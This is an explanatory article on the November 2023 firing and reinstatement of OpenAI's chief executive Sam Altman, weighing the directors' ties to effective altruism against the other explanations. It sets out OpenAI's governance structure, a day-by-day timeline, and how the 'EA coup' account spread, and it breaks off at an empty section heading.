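# Was effective altruism behind the November 2023 firing of Sam Altman?

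## OpenAI's board, effective altruism and the five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal were set to leave. The board had given only a brief, general reason. Two of the four directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, a movement of donors, researchers and philosophers, some of whom regard advanced AI as a danger to humanity. Many investors, executives and journalists concluded that the movement was behind the firing. Others blamed Altman's conduct, the board's inexperience or the money at stake. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what effective altruists believe and what unusual legal powers OpenAI's directors held.

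### Effective altruism

Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then try to act on the answer. The name dates from 2011, and the philosophers Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill did much to shape the ideas. Members of the movement (EA for short) aim to count everyone's well-being equally, however far away the person lives. They often compare causes by how large the problem is, how much of it more effort could solve, and how little others already spend on it. Many favour global health or the welfare of farmed animals on these grounds. Others include future generations among the people they can help. They place great value on even a small reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that ends human civilisation, because it would kill people then living and prevent all the lives that might have followed. Effective altruists counted advanced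 AI among such risks early on. From the late 2000s, people who evaluated charities began to mix with members of small institutes and online forums devoted to machine intelligence and human extinction. Effective altruists then put money and careers into AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, although many people in that field have no link to the movement.

By late 2023 effective altruism's reputation had suffered badly. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been one of the movement's major funders, and in 2021 had set up a foundation that gave to EA organisations. The foundation shut down when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, almost exactly a year before OpenAI's board fired Altman. The collapse brought effective altruism more public attention than it had ever had, much of it hostile.

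### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity. Its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, described a research organisation "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". But the research needed far more computing power than OpenAI had planned for, and donors were unlikely to supply the billions of dollars this would cost. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a compromise, which it called a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could profit from their stakes only up to a ceiling. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on an investment of $10 million. Anything above the ceilings belonged to the nonprofit.

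The nonprofit also kept control of the company through its board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI wrote in its Charter, a statement of principles, that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interest, and company directors ordinarily owe it to the corporation and its shareholders. OpenAI also promised in the Charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead.

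Investors and employees had fair warning of this. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the operating agreement for one of the companies in the structure, had a notice on its first page that the duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that the company "may never make a profit." The directors were still subject to ordinary law. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that they sat on the board of a nonprofit corporation and owed it the usual duties, including loyalty, which typically requires freedom from conflicts of interest.

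The arrangement gave investors little formal power. Microsoft had pledged as much as $13 billion but had no seat on the board. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* remarked on how few people governed a company reportedly worth $80 billion. Fortune (2023) noted that shareholders can normally vote out directors whose decisions they dislike, but OpenAI's investors could not.

The directors, however, could easily remove one another. Under the bylaws in the 2017 filing, they were also the nonprofit's only members, and only members could elect or remove directors. They could remove any director at any time, "with or without cause". A special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, which would have alerted the director being removed. But the members could also act by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice, as soon as enough of them had signed.

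These bylaws allowed no more than seven directors, but the board had eight in March 2019, so OpenAI must have changed at least that limit by then. The majority rule seems to have stayed in place. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports the findings of David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was an expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Schizer found that until October 2025 a simple majority of the nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, and that dismissal now takes two-thirds of the directors who are not employees. That change came with a wider reorganisation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation with conventional shares, and the nonprofit kept a 26% stake and the right to appoint the corporation's directors.

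### The six directors

In November 2023 the board had six members:

- **Sam Altman**, co-founder and chief executive.
- **Greg Brockman**, co-founder, president and chairman of the board.
- **Ilya Sutskever**, co-founder and chief scientist.
- **Adam D'Angelo**, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and a director since at least 2019.
- **Tasha McCauley**, a technology entrepreneur, also a director since at least 2019.
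- **Helen Toner**, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre.

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the independent directors, who did not work for OpenAI and held no equity in it. McCauley and Toner are the two with documented links to effective altruist organisations.

Sutskever and the three independent directors moved against Altman, and their four votes were just enough for a majority, The Economist reported in *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and former Republican congressman Will Hurd had all left the board earlier in 2023 without being replaced. If they had stayed, four votes would not have been a majority.

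### Five days

At about noon in California on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call from Las Vegas and learned that the board had fired him. He had five to ten minutes' warning. Sutskever told Brockman on a second call within half an hour, and the board then published its decision.

In a short announcement on its website, OpenAI (2023) said that the directors had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". They no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent one. Brockman would lose the chairmanship but keep his job. In a separate statement, the directors thanked Altman for his contributions, recalled that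 OpenAI "was deliberately structured to advance our mission" and said that new leadership was necessary.

The board gave no example of what Altman had concealed or misstated, and did not mention a disagreement about AI safety. Readers soon began to suggest their own reasons for the firing. Brockman resigned the same day, and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also resigned. Microsoft had received almost no notice of the firing.

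**Saturday 18 November.** Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, tried to calm the staff with a memo, quoted in RTÉ's *Timeline*, in which he attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board" and ruled out "malfeasance". Investors were already working to bring Altman back, including Khosla Ventures, an early backer that publicly supported his return, and Thrive Capital, which was leading a large purchase of OpenAI shares. The press reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and reinstate Altman, but the deadline for a deal passed without one.

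On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as mediator. Murati, who had been interim chief executive for two days, wanted to rehire them both. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former chief executive of the video-streaming service Twitch. The directors also approached the rival company Anthropic about a merger and about its chief executive taking the job, but neither happened.

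Shear was hardly a defender of the way the directors had gone about it. In a post which Good Morning America's *4 days from fired to re-hired* (2023) reproduces, the new chief executive wrote that the process had been "handled very badly, which has seriously damaged our trust", and Shear promised an investigation. Nadella meanwhile announced that Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team, with room for colleagues who wanted to follow them. (Some timelines put Shear's appointment and the Microsoft announcement on 20 November. Both came late on Sunday night in California, when it was already Monday in Europe.)

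**Monday 20 November.** OpenAI employees wrote to the board that they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft unless every director resigned after appointing two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and Altman and Brockman were reinstated. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed much of the letter. The signatories called the directors incapable of overseeing the company and said Microsoft had assured them of a position for every OpenAI employee. They also wrote that the board had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", an accusation that was later used in the argument about ideology. According to another passage, printed in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, the leadership team had proposed during the weekend's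 talks that the directors resign, as the most stabilising course, and the directors had responded by replacing Murati.

About 500 people had signed when the letter first reached the press. By the end of the day 747 out of 770 had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman's ousting* (2023). They included Murati and Sutskever, who had helped to fire Altman three days before and now wrote publicly, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." That left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner defending the decision. They held three of the four remaining board seats, so nobody could outvote them, and on Monday they showed no sign of giving way. Some investors were looking into legal action. Nadella said he would back Altman at either OpenAI or Microsoft.

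Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle for Sam Altman to return", with a new board of three (PBS, 2023). Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce who had chaired Twitter's board before Musk bought the company, became chair. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined, and D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to stay. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but did not immediately return to the board.

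Altman also accepted an inquiry into his conduct and the events around the firing, which the law firm WilmerHale later carried out. He formally returned before the end of the month. In messages to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that he harboured "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and thanked Toner and McCauley for their part in reaching the settlement. Murati returned as chief technology officer. Microsoft, which had learned of the firing at the last moment, gained a non-voting observer on the board.

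### The rival readings

The chronology is largely settled, but people still disagree about why the directors acted and what their defeat meant. On the EA-coup reading, effective altruist beliefs or loyalties caused the firing, and the board's complaint about Altman's candour was at most a pretext. The directors give the trust explanation, that they could no longer rely on what Altman told them. One departing director said the decision concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", in a remark quoted by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Those who favour the governance-failure reading put less weight on anyone's philosophy than on the power of staff and investors and the makeup of the board, which Fortune (2023) called "fairly small and inexperienced". The purge reading is mainly about the aftermath, and its supporters say Altman's side used the settlement to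 remove the directors who cared about safety.

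## What ties the directors had to effective altruism

People who argue about the firing mostly agree that some of the directors had ties to effective altruism, but they can mean different things by "ties". A director might call herself an effective altruist, or have worked for an organisation in the movement. She might sit on such an organisation's board, which brings legal duties towards it, or depend on money from EA donors. Or she might have friends and relatives in the movement. Having one of these ties does not imply having another. For example, an academic can accept a grant from an EA donor without sharing the donor's philosophy, and a committed effective altruist may work for an ordinary company.

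How people described themselves in late 2023 is an especially poor guide to their ties to effective altruism (EA), so a director's silence about it proves little. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*, Hao (2025) describes how many people in technology dropped the EA label after FTX collapsed a year earlier, while the movement's social networks, values and vocabulary persisted.

### Helen Toner

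Toner's ties are the oldest and the best documented. She came across effective altruism as a student in Melbourne, and in October 2014 she published *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* on the movement's online forum, signing it only "Helen". (The author of a 2019 rebuttal, *Effective altruism is an ideology not just a question*, gave her full name and called the post "widely-cited".)

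Toner argued that feminism and secularism are answers to questions, whereas effective altruism is only a question: "How can I do the most good, with the resources available to ..." She described its favourite causes, such as extreme poverty, animal welfare and future generations, as best guesses that members should drop if the evidence changed. She also advised readers not to call themselves "effective altruists", because she thought the phrase sounds to outsiders like a boast that one's good deeds work. She suggested alternatives such as "aspiring effective altruist" and "member of the Effective Altruism movement".

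So Toner had reasons for avoiding the label other than wanting distance from the movement. She wrote throughout as one of "us", and ended by saying that she could imagine one day disagreeing with the people in the movement, but not giving up the question. One reader objected that effective altruism also involves a method, including counting everyone roughly equally and being willing to compare all the options. Toner agreed, and said she would add that if she rewrote the post. This is good evidence of her beliefs in the year she graduated, but weaker evidence of her beliefs nine years later.

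After university, Toner went to work for the movement's institutions. She joined GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder that grew out of GiveWell's partnership with the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. At Open Philanthropy she worked on AI policy, and in 2017 she recommended a $1.5 million grant to UCLA's law school for research on governing advanced AI.

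In January 2019 Helen Toner became director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Open Philanthropy had set up with a grant of $55 million over five years. She still worked there when the board voted to remove Altman, almost five years after leaving Open Philanthropy.

OpenAI knew about Helen Toner's background when it appointed her to the board. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2021) mentioned her time at Open Philanthropy and said that choosing her advanced its "dedication to the safe and responsible deployment of technology". Altman praised her understanding of AI "with an emphasis on safety", and Brockman said he valued her thinking about long-term risks.

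After the firing, Toner talked about the board's motives but said very little about her own relation to effective altruism. In the interview and posts quoted in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident* (Robison, 2023), she denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI down and said she would keep working on AI policy, safety and security. She neither confirmed nor denied a connection to the movement in them.

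### Tasha McCauley

McCauley held the most formal EA position of any director. She became a trustee of Effective Ventures UK in 2021 and was still one when the board fired Altman. Several of the movement's central organisations were legally part of Effective Ventures, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. As a trustee, McCauley shared legal responsibility for running it.

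*Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* (Gledhill, 2024) announced in February 2024 that McCauley and a fellow trustee, Claire Zabel, would step down within weeks. Both had wanted to leave about a year earlier, well before the firing, but had stayed to guide the charity through the aftermath of FTX's collapse and to recruit successors. A later notice, *Patrick Gruban has joined the EV UK board*, confirmed that they had left.

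McCauley and Toner also knew each other from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began in Oxford. The day after the firing, the technology writer John Loeber reported in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that both women sat on GovAI's six-person advisory board, alongside an Open Philanthropy employee and GovAI's founder, and that most of GovAI's money had come from Open Philanthropy. In 2017, Toner had recommended a $260,000 grant for work on technological risk by Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary who is now an affiliate of GovAI.

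Loeber called GovAI "highly ideological" and thought it wrong for two of OpenAI's six directors to be so close to it. One reader commented under the essay that this description was too simple. GovAI studies how governments and companies should handle AI, as do many people with no connection to EA. Its funding and some of its people came from the movement, so it is at least close to EA. GovAI now lists McCauley and Toner on its board of directors, which has more authority than the advisory seats they held in 2023.

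McCauley seems never to have said publicly whether she considers herself an effective altruist. Her trusteeship is strong evidence that she supported the movement's institutions, but it doesn't show her views on questions such as how fast companies should develop AI.

### Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo

Sutskever worried about advanced AI at least as visibly as Toner did. In July 2023 he became joint leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever has no known job or board seat at an EA organisation, or grant from one, and he had reached his views as one of the field's leading researchers, though some people took his role on the team as a sign that he belonged to the movement.

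Sutskever's sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman also suggests that he was not close to Toner and McCauley, the two directors with such ties. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he told OpenAI's lawyer in October 2025 that he had not dealt with Toner "too frequently" in 2023 before they discussed Altman's management, and that he had not seen much of McCauley either. He had only "vague knowledge" that Toner had once been connected with Open Philanthropy. He also disapproved of a paper she published in October 2023, which he remembered as praising OpenAI's rival Anthropic. He considered it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to write, and at one point he supported removing her from the board.

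As a witness, Sutskever had some reason to play down his links with directors who had become unpopular. Still, his earlier support for removing Toner would be odd if he had been their loyal ally.

D'Angelo's relationship to effective altruism is harder to judge, because he had a long business connection with Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of the movement. He worked with Moskovitz at Facebook in its early years, became its chief technology officer, and later sat on the board of Asana, the software company Moskovitz co-founded. Such connections are common in Silicon Valley, and D'Angelo is not known to have worked for an EA organisation, helped to govern one or described himself as an effective altruist.

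Loeber saw D'Angelo's conflict of interest as commercial. D'Angelo was developing Poe, a chat platform that used OpenAI's models and partly competed with its products, and Loeber thought he should have resigned when he began working on Poe.

| Director | Own description | Employment | Board or advisory seat | Funding | Family or friendship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | Wrote as a member of the movement in 2014 | GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, before 2019 | GovAI, advisory | Open Philanthropy paid to set up CSET, her employer | Former colleague of Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy |
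| McCauley | None known | None known | Effective Ventures UK, trustee from 2021 to 2024; GovAI, advisory | GovAI funded mostly by Open Philanthropy | Served with Toner at GovAI |
| Sutskever | None known | None known | None known | None known personally | None known |
| D'Angelo | None known | None known | None known at an EA organisation | None known | Former colleague of Moskovitz |

### Open Philanthropy's seat

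Open Philanthropy once had a seat on OpenAI's board. In March 2017 it recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join the board and, with one other director, oversee safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety.

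The reasoning was typical of effective altruism: a small chance of a very large effect could justify spending a lot of money. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI that could transform the world arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be far more influential than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It therefore saw value in knowing OpenAI well and having a voice inside it. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for basic research, careful study of future policy problems, and work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Open Philanthropy hoped to bring OpenAI closer to other groups concerned about AI risk, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which it also funded.

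Open Philanthropy's announcement gives some support to the suspicion that effective altruists sought influence over OpenAI, since it describes the funder joining OpenAI's board to change its priorities. But OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy first, asking about money for safety research, and OpenAI staff reviewed the announcement before Open Philanthropy published it. The two organisations also expected to disagree at times. OpenAI had initially emphasised distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought keeping some breakthroughs secret might prove safer.

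Altman seems to have felt little pressure to accept the deal. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the EA Forum, Moskovitz summed up Altman's attitude as "we'd love to have you. no worries if not." After going back over the events with Karnofsky, Moskovitz also wrote that Karnofsky had used the seat to encourage OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it was hard to tell what difference this had made. Moskovitz was Open Philanthropy's main funder, so he was not a neutral judge of the grant.

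Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, and that her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Paul Christiano, another OpenAI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, lived there too. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei later married. When the Amodeis left OpenAI and launched Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021, Karnofsky was an OpenAI director married to a co-founder of a competing company. Daniela Amodei is now Anthropic's president, and Karnofsky has disclosed a financial interest in both companies through her.

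Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in autumn 2021, citing the potential conflict. OpenAI had announced Toner's appointment on 8 September, and in October or November it replaced Karnofsky's name with hers in the list of directors on its website. Loeber inferred from this, and from their shared history at Open Philanthropy, that Karnofsky had chosen her to take his place. Australian journalists later reported that he had invited her to do so.

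Open Philanthropy probably had no permanent claim to Toner's seat, although Loeber's description of it as "bought-and-paid-for" suggests one. The grant covered three years, and Open Philanthropy mentioned no right to name a successor when it announced the deal. A commenter under Loeber's essay made much the same point and added that Toner could not have chosen her own successor either. Karnofsky could recommend Toner, a former colleague, but the directors had to elect her, and Altman and Brockman publicly welcomed her.

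No one has shown that McCauley came to the board through Open Philanthropy's deal. Loeber found her name in OpenAI's tax filing for 2018 but no record of when she joined that year or who proposed her. She became a trustee of Effective Ventures UK only in 2021, so that position cannot explain her OpenAI seat. D'Angelo joined the board in April 2018, two months after Elon Musk left.

### Emmett Shear

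The directors made Shear interim chief executive on 19 November. He had no vote on the firing, but commentators who already suspected effective altruists took his appointment as further evidence. They called him EA-friendly, or a "doomer", a dismissive word for people who think AI may well end in catastrophe. Earlier in 2023 he had said publicly that AI development should slow down, and put the probability of disaster between 5% and 50%.

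Many effective altruists would agree with those opinions, but so would AI researchers with no interest in the movement. The description seems to have rested only on Shear's opinions, since he had no known job or board seat at an EA organisation and no known grant from one. When he took the job, he also wrote that he would not have been crazy enough to accept it without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

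### What such ties can show

Toner and McCauley worked in the same small professional circle, and both probably took the long-term dangers of AI seriously. That could have mattered on a board of six. Loeber's main worry was that the two would vote alike so predictably that OpenAI did not really have two independent opinions. This would not have required any planning, since people who read the same research and trust the same colleagues often come to similar conclusions.

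According to Hao, Anthropic's founders had come to see Altman's alleged lack of openness as a moral failing that might endanger humanity, and after they left OpenAI, a growing number of people who worried about AI risk saw him "in the worst light possible". If Toner and McCauley heard such views from people they respected, they might have been quicker to believe the worst when Sutskever brought them his own complaints. That is plausible, but Hao was describing a whole community, and her account of it doesn't show that either director made up her mind this way.

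Funding is even weaker evidence, because so much of the money for AI safety came from the same donors. Hao cites estimates that spending on EA-backed safety research passed $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, largely because of Open Philanthropy and Bankman-Fried's foundation. A board looking for directors who knew about AI risk would have had trouble finding many whose employers had never received an Open Philanthropy grant.

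Toner's and McCauley's biographies cannot show that anyone told them how to vote, or that the two had agreed on a plan to take over the company. That would take messages, meetings or a witness. Karnofsky had left the board two years before the firing, and the three years of grant payments were over. Even Loeber, who thought several of the directors had conflicts of interest, wrote that he was not accusing anyone of having acted on one. Whether the vote would have gone the same way without the two women depends on what Sutskever and D'Angelo thought of Altman.

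Altman also had connections to effective altruists, so a director's connections alone do not prove allegiance to the movement. He was co-chair of OpenAI when it approached Open Philanthropy for money, and Open Philanthropy described the company's leadership at the time as "highly value-aligned with us".

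## The case that effective altruists staged a coup

Vinod Khosla, whose firm had been the first venture investor in OpenAI, wrote in The Information on 20 November 2023, three days after the firing, that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" could have set back the benefits of AI, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also argued that "fancy titles" such as Toner's at Georgetown can give a false sense of understanding how entrepreneurs innovate, and that the best companies are led by their founders. Khosla's firm reposted the passage about effective altruism on its website under the title *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*.

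Khosla and many others who blamed effective altruism that week had money at stake. Still, a reasonable person could have found the argument for their suspicion convincing at the time.

### The argument

The argument starts with the vote to remove Altman, which needed four of the six directors. Toner and McCauley cast two of those four votes, so either could have blocked it. Both came from effective altruism, whose members had warned for years that advanced AI might end human civilisation. Someone who believes that has a reason to remove a chief executive they think is moving too fast, even a very successful one.

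The case also rested on the lack of any other explanation. The directors had given no example to back up their complaint about Altman's candour, and Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had ruled out malfeasance. The firing also obviously endangered a sale of employees' shares that OpenAI had been about to complete, which valued the company at $86 billion. Directors who cared about the company's value would hardly have risked so much over a vague failure of communication, but directors who thought human survival was at stake might have.

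The Daily Beast's opinion column *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* put these steps together most fully. The columnist called the board's stated reason a "flimsy pretext" and wrote that Altman's removal "was not about misconduct; it was about ideology". The motivating force, in this account, was the belief that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, which the columnist attributed, in varying degrees, to everyone behind the vote.

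Other statements seemed to support this theory. Sutskever told a staff meeting after the firing that the board had acted so that OpenAI would build AGI "that benefits all of humanity", and some employees took this to mean that Altman had been developing the technology too quickly. The employees' letter accused the directors of saying that the destruction of OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. Shear, whom the directors chose as interim chief executive, had said in September that if AI was advancing at a speed of ten, people should aim for a one or a two.

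Shortly before the firing, VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked OpenAI about the board's links to effective altruism. OpenAI replied, in a statement that Gizmodo and others later quoted, "None of our board members are effective altruists." Toner's old job at Open Philanthropy and McCauley's trusteeship were public, and to people who looked them up after the firing, the denial looked like concealment. But OpenAI's press office issued the statement, and neither Toner nor McCauley is known to have asked for it.

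The weakest step is the claim that no other explanation was available. Lightcap ruled out malfeasance, but in the same sentence, which Casey Newton quoted in full in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, he also ruled out anything to do with OpenAI's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices". The Daily Beast's columnist used only the first half. Anyone who takes Lightcap's word about malfeasance ought to take his word about safety too. Shear also wrote that the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that".

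Those denials have limits. Lightcap had not been on the board and was trying to keep frightened employees together. The directors had just hired Shear, and a director could be deeply afraid of AI without having any "specific disagreement" with Altman. Still, people were offering other explanations by Monday. Newton pointed out that Altman was also raising a venture fund, seeking billions of dollars for a company to make AI chips, and promoting Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes. The chip company might have sped up AI development considerably. Newton asked what Altman had told the board about these projects, and when, a question that could matter to any director, effective altruist or not.

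The enormous cost of the firing is also weaker evidence of EA beliefs than it first appears. OpenAI had warned its investors that the mission came first, and Newton described the board's job as "explicitly to ignore any concerns about money in favor of safe AI development", so a conscientious director who had never heard of effective altruism could have accepted the same loss.

### A plot or a shared outlook

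Some of those who blamed effective altruists described a takeover. The Daily Beast's columnist wrote that "a tiny group of doomsayers hijacked OpenAI", and suggested that the group's influence over AI policy extended to Toner's research centre in Washington. *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* (Orlowski, 2023), published on the website Spiked, describes OpenAI as a company founded on the movement's principles, whose board "consists of EA enthusiasts" and could destroy the firm if it strayed from those principles.

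Orlowski was wrong about how OpenAI worked. OpenAI's Charter does not mention effective altruism. The board also included Altman and Brockman, whom nobody suspected of taking part in a plot, and Sutskever and D'Angelo, who had no documented role in the movement. A coordinated plot would have needed a leader. The Daily Beast's columnist noted that Sutskever was widely considered the leader, but added that his public regret made it unclear whether he had led or followed. The column cites no message or witness pointing to a plan, and relies on the directors' careers and opinions.

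Others made the more modest claim that shared beliefs had made it thinkable to remove Altman. In this version nobody had to plan anything, because Toner and McCauley would have come to the board already inclined to see a fast-moving AI company as a danger, and less worried than most directors about losing investors' money. Khosla's word "misapplication" suggests something like this. So does Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, an essay written on the Monday after the firing. It lumped together "safetyists", "decels" (short for decelerationists, people who want AI to develop more slowly), "doomers" and effective altruists, and compared their influence to that of the experts behind pandemic lockdowns. But the essay acknowledged that these groups "do not overlap 100%", that not every director belonged to one of them, and that nobody yet knew for sure what the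 board had panicked over.

The modest version is much more plausible, but it explains much less. It is consistent with everything known about Toner and McCauley, and it would be strange if their views on AI had played no part in how they judged the head of an AI company. But Toner had been on the board for two years and McCauley for about five, presumably with much the same beliefs throughout, so those beliefs cannot explain why the board acted in November 2023. Nor can they explain why Sutskever and D'Angelo agreed.

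Semafor, a news start-up, made a different accusation on 21 November, that effective altruists were unworldly and bad at running things. In an article about how the AI industry was turning on effective altruism, its journalists wrote of the movement's "strange detachment from practical expertise" and joked that its followers "seem to be more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". This accusation could be true even if Toner and McCauley had voted for reasons unrelated to AI risk.

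### How the account spread

Some people close to Altman were worried about effective altruists before the board acted. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* describes a private dinner in Los Angeles shortly before the firing, drawing on Keach Hagey's biography of Altman. Thiel, a prominent investor, told Altman that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting that AI will kill everyone, had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff".

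OpenAI's executives had similar worries. Two days before the firing, according to The Wall Street Journal, they were discussing how to stop the press from portraying them as "a bunch of effective altruists", in a Slack channel that included Sutskever. One senior executive wrote that OpenAI needed to "uplevel" its "independence", which the newspaper took to mean distancing itself further from the movement. The newspaper also reported, as quoted in a reader's comment under the Infonomena essay, that Altman thought people "overly concerned with safety and influenced by effective altruism" had taken over the board.

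Altman's circle was already suspicious of the movement before the firing, so many of his allies probably meant it when they blamed effective altruists. But that earlier suspicion also makes their accusation weaker evidence of what the directors were thinking on 17 November.

People called the firing a coup before they attributed it to effective altruism. At least two employees asked Sutskever at the staff meeting whether it was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript quoted in the online discussion *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*. The technology journalist Kara Swisher posted that her sources put Sutskever "at the center of this" and described growing tensions with Altman and Brockman. On Saturday, Matt O'Brien's Associated Press story *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (2023) quoted Brockman's statement that he and Altman were "shocked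 and saddened". The investor Ron Conway compared the firing to the Apple board's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985.

Effective altruists were among the first to point out the connection to their movement. In the EA Forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, a participant thought it "worth noting" that two of the four remaining directors, Toner and McCauley, were associated with EA.

By Sunday 19 November the press had begun to present the firing as a battle between two camps. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (The Economist, 2023) carried the subheading "Doomers and boomers are fighting for AI dominance", although it also said that the board's reasons were unclear and mentioned rumours about Altman's side projects.

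Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, gave the theory its best-known wording. He wrote that if the firing was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup at OpenAI", the board had "torched $80B of value", destroyed "a shining star of American capitalism" and could expect investors to sue. People who quote only the middle of the post tend to miss the "if". Armstrong offered no evidence that the directors had staged such a coup.

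Fortune's cryptocurrency newsletter quoted Armstrong on the morning of Monday 20 November, in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023). Sam Bankman-Fried had been convicted of fraud earlier that month, and the newsletter opened with the coincidence that a start-up founded by a man named Sam had imploded in November for the second year running. Roberts saw a link to effective altruism as the real overlap between FTX and OpenAI. At FTX, he wrote, talk of altruism had been a cover for robbing people, while OpenAI's situation was "more complicated". He did not know whether Sutskever counted as an effective altruist but repeated The Atlantic's account of him leading employees in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and burning a wooden effigy representing an AI with the wrong goals. Roberts conceded that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed to the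 crisis, but he was more confident that the crisis would make the movement even less popular.

Khosla's essay appeared the same day and Semafor's article the day after. On Wednesday 22 November The Wall Street Journal published McMillan and Seetharaman's *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (2023), whose full headline continues "and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI". The headline stated this as fact, whereas Armstrong, whom Fortune had quoted two days earlier, had written "if". Altman already had a deal to return by then, so the article came too late to affect the negotiations, but it helped shape how many people remembered them.

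The directors did very little to stop any of this. After the weekend's talks failed, they put out a statement, which the Australian news site Crikey printed in part. They called their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and complained of Altman's behaviour and "lack of transparency", again without an example. To someone who already suspected the directors were zealots, talk of defending a mission without any facts would have sounded like confirmation. Crikey's writer observed that analysts, without much information, had relied on context and forced the firing into the existing fight between technology's optimists and its doomers.

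Other theories also circulated in the absence of an explanation. A Columbia Journalism Review retrospective on the coverage mentioned both reports of infighting centred on Toner and a rumour that OpenAI had made a dramatic technical breakthrough. Several sources later "poured cold water" on the rumour. Newton thought the silence had made Altman the hero of the story, because each official statement seemed to clear him of something and none contained a specific accusation.

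### The campaign from Altman's house

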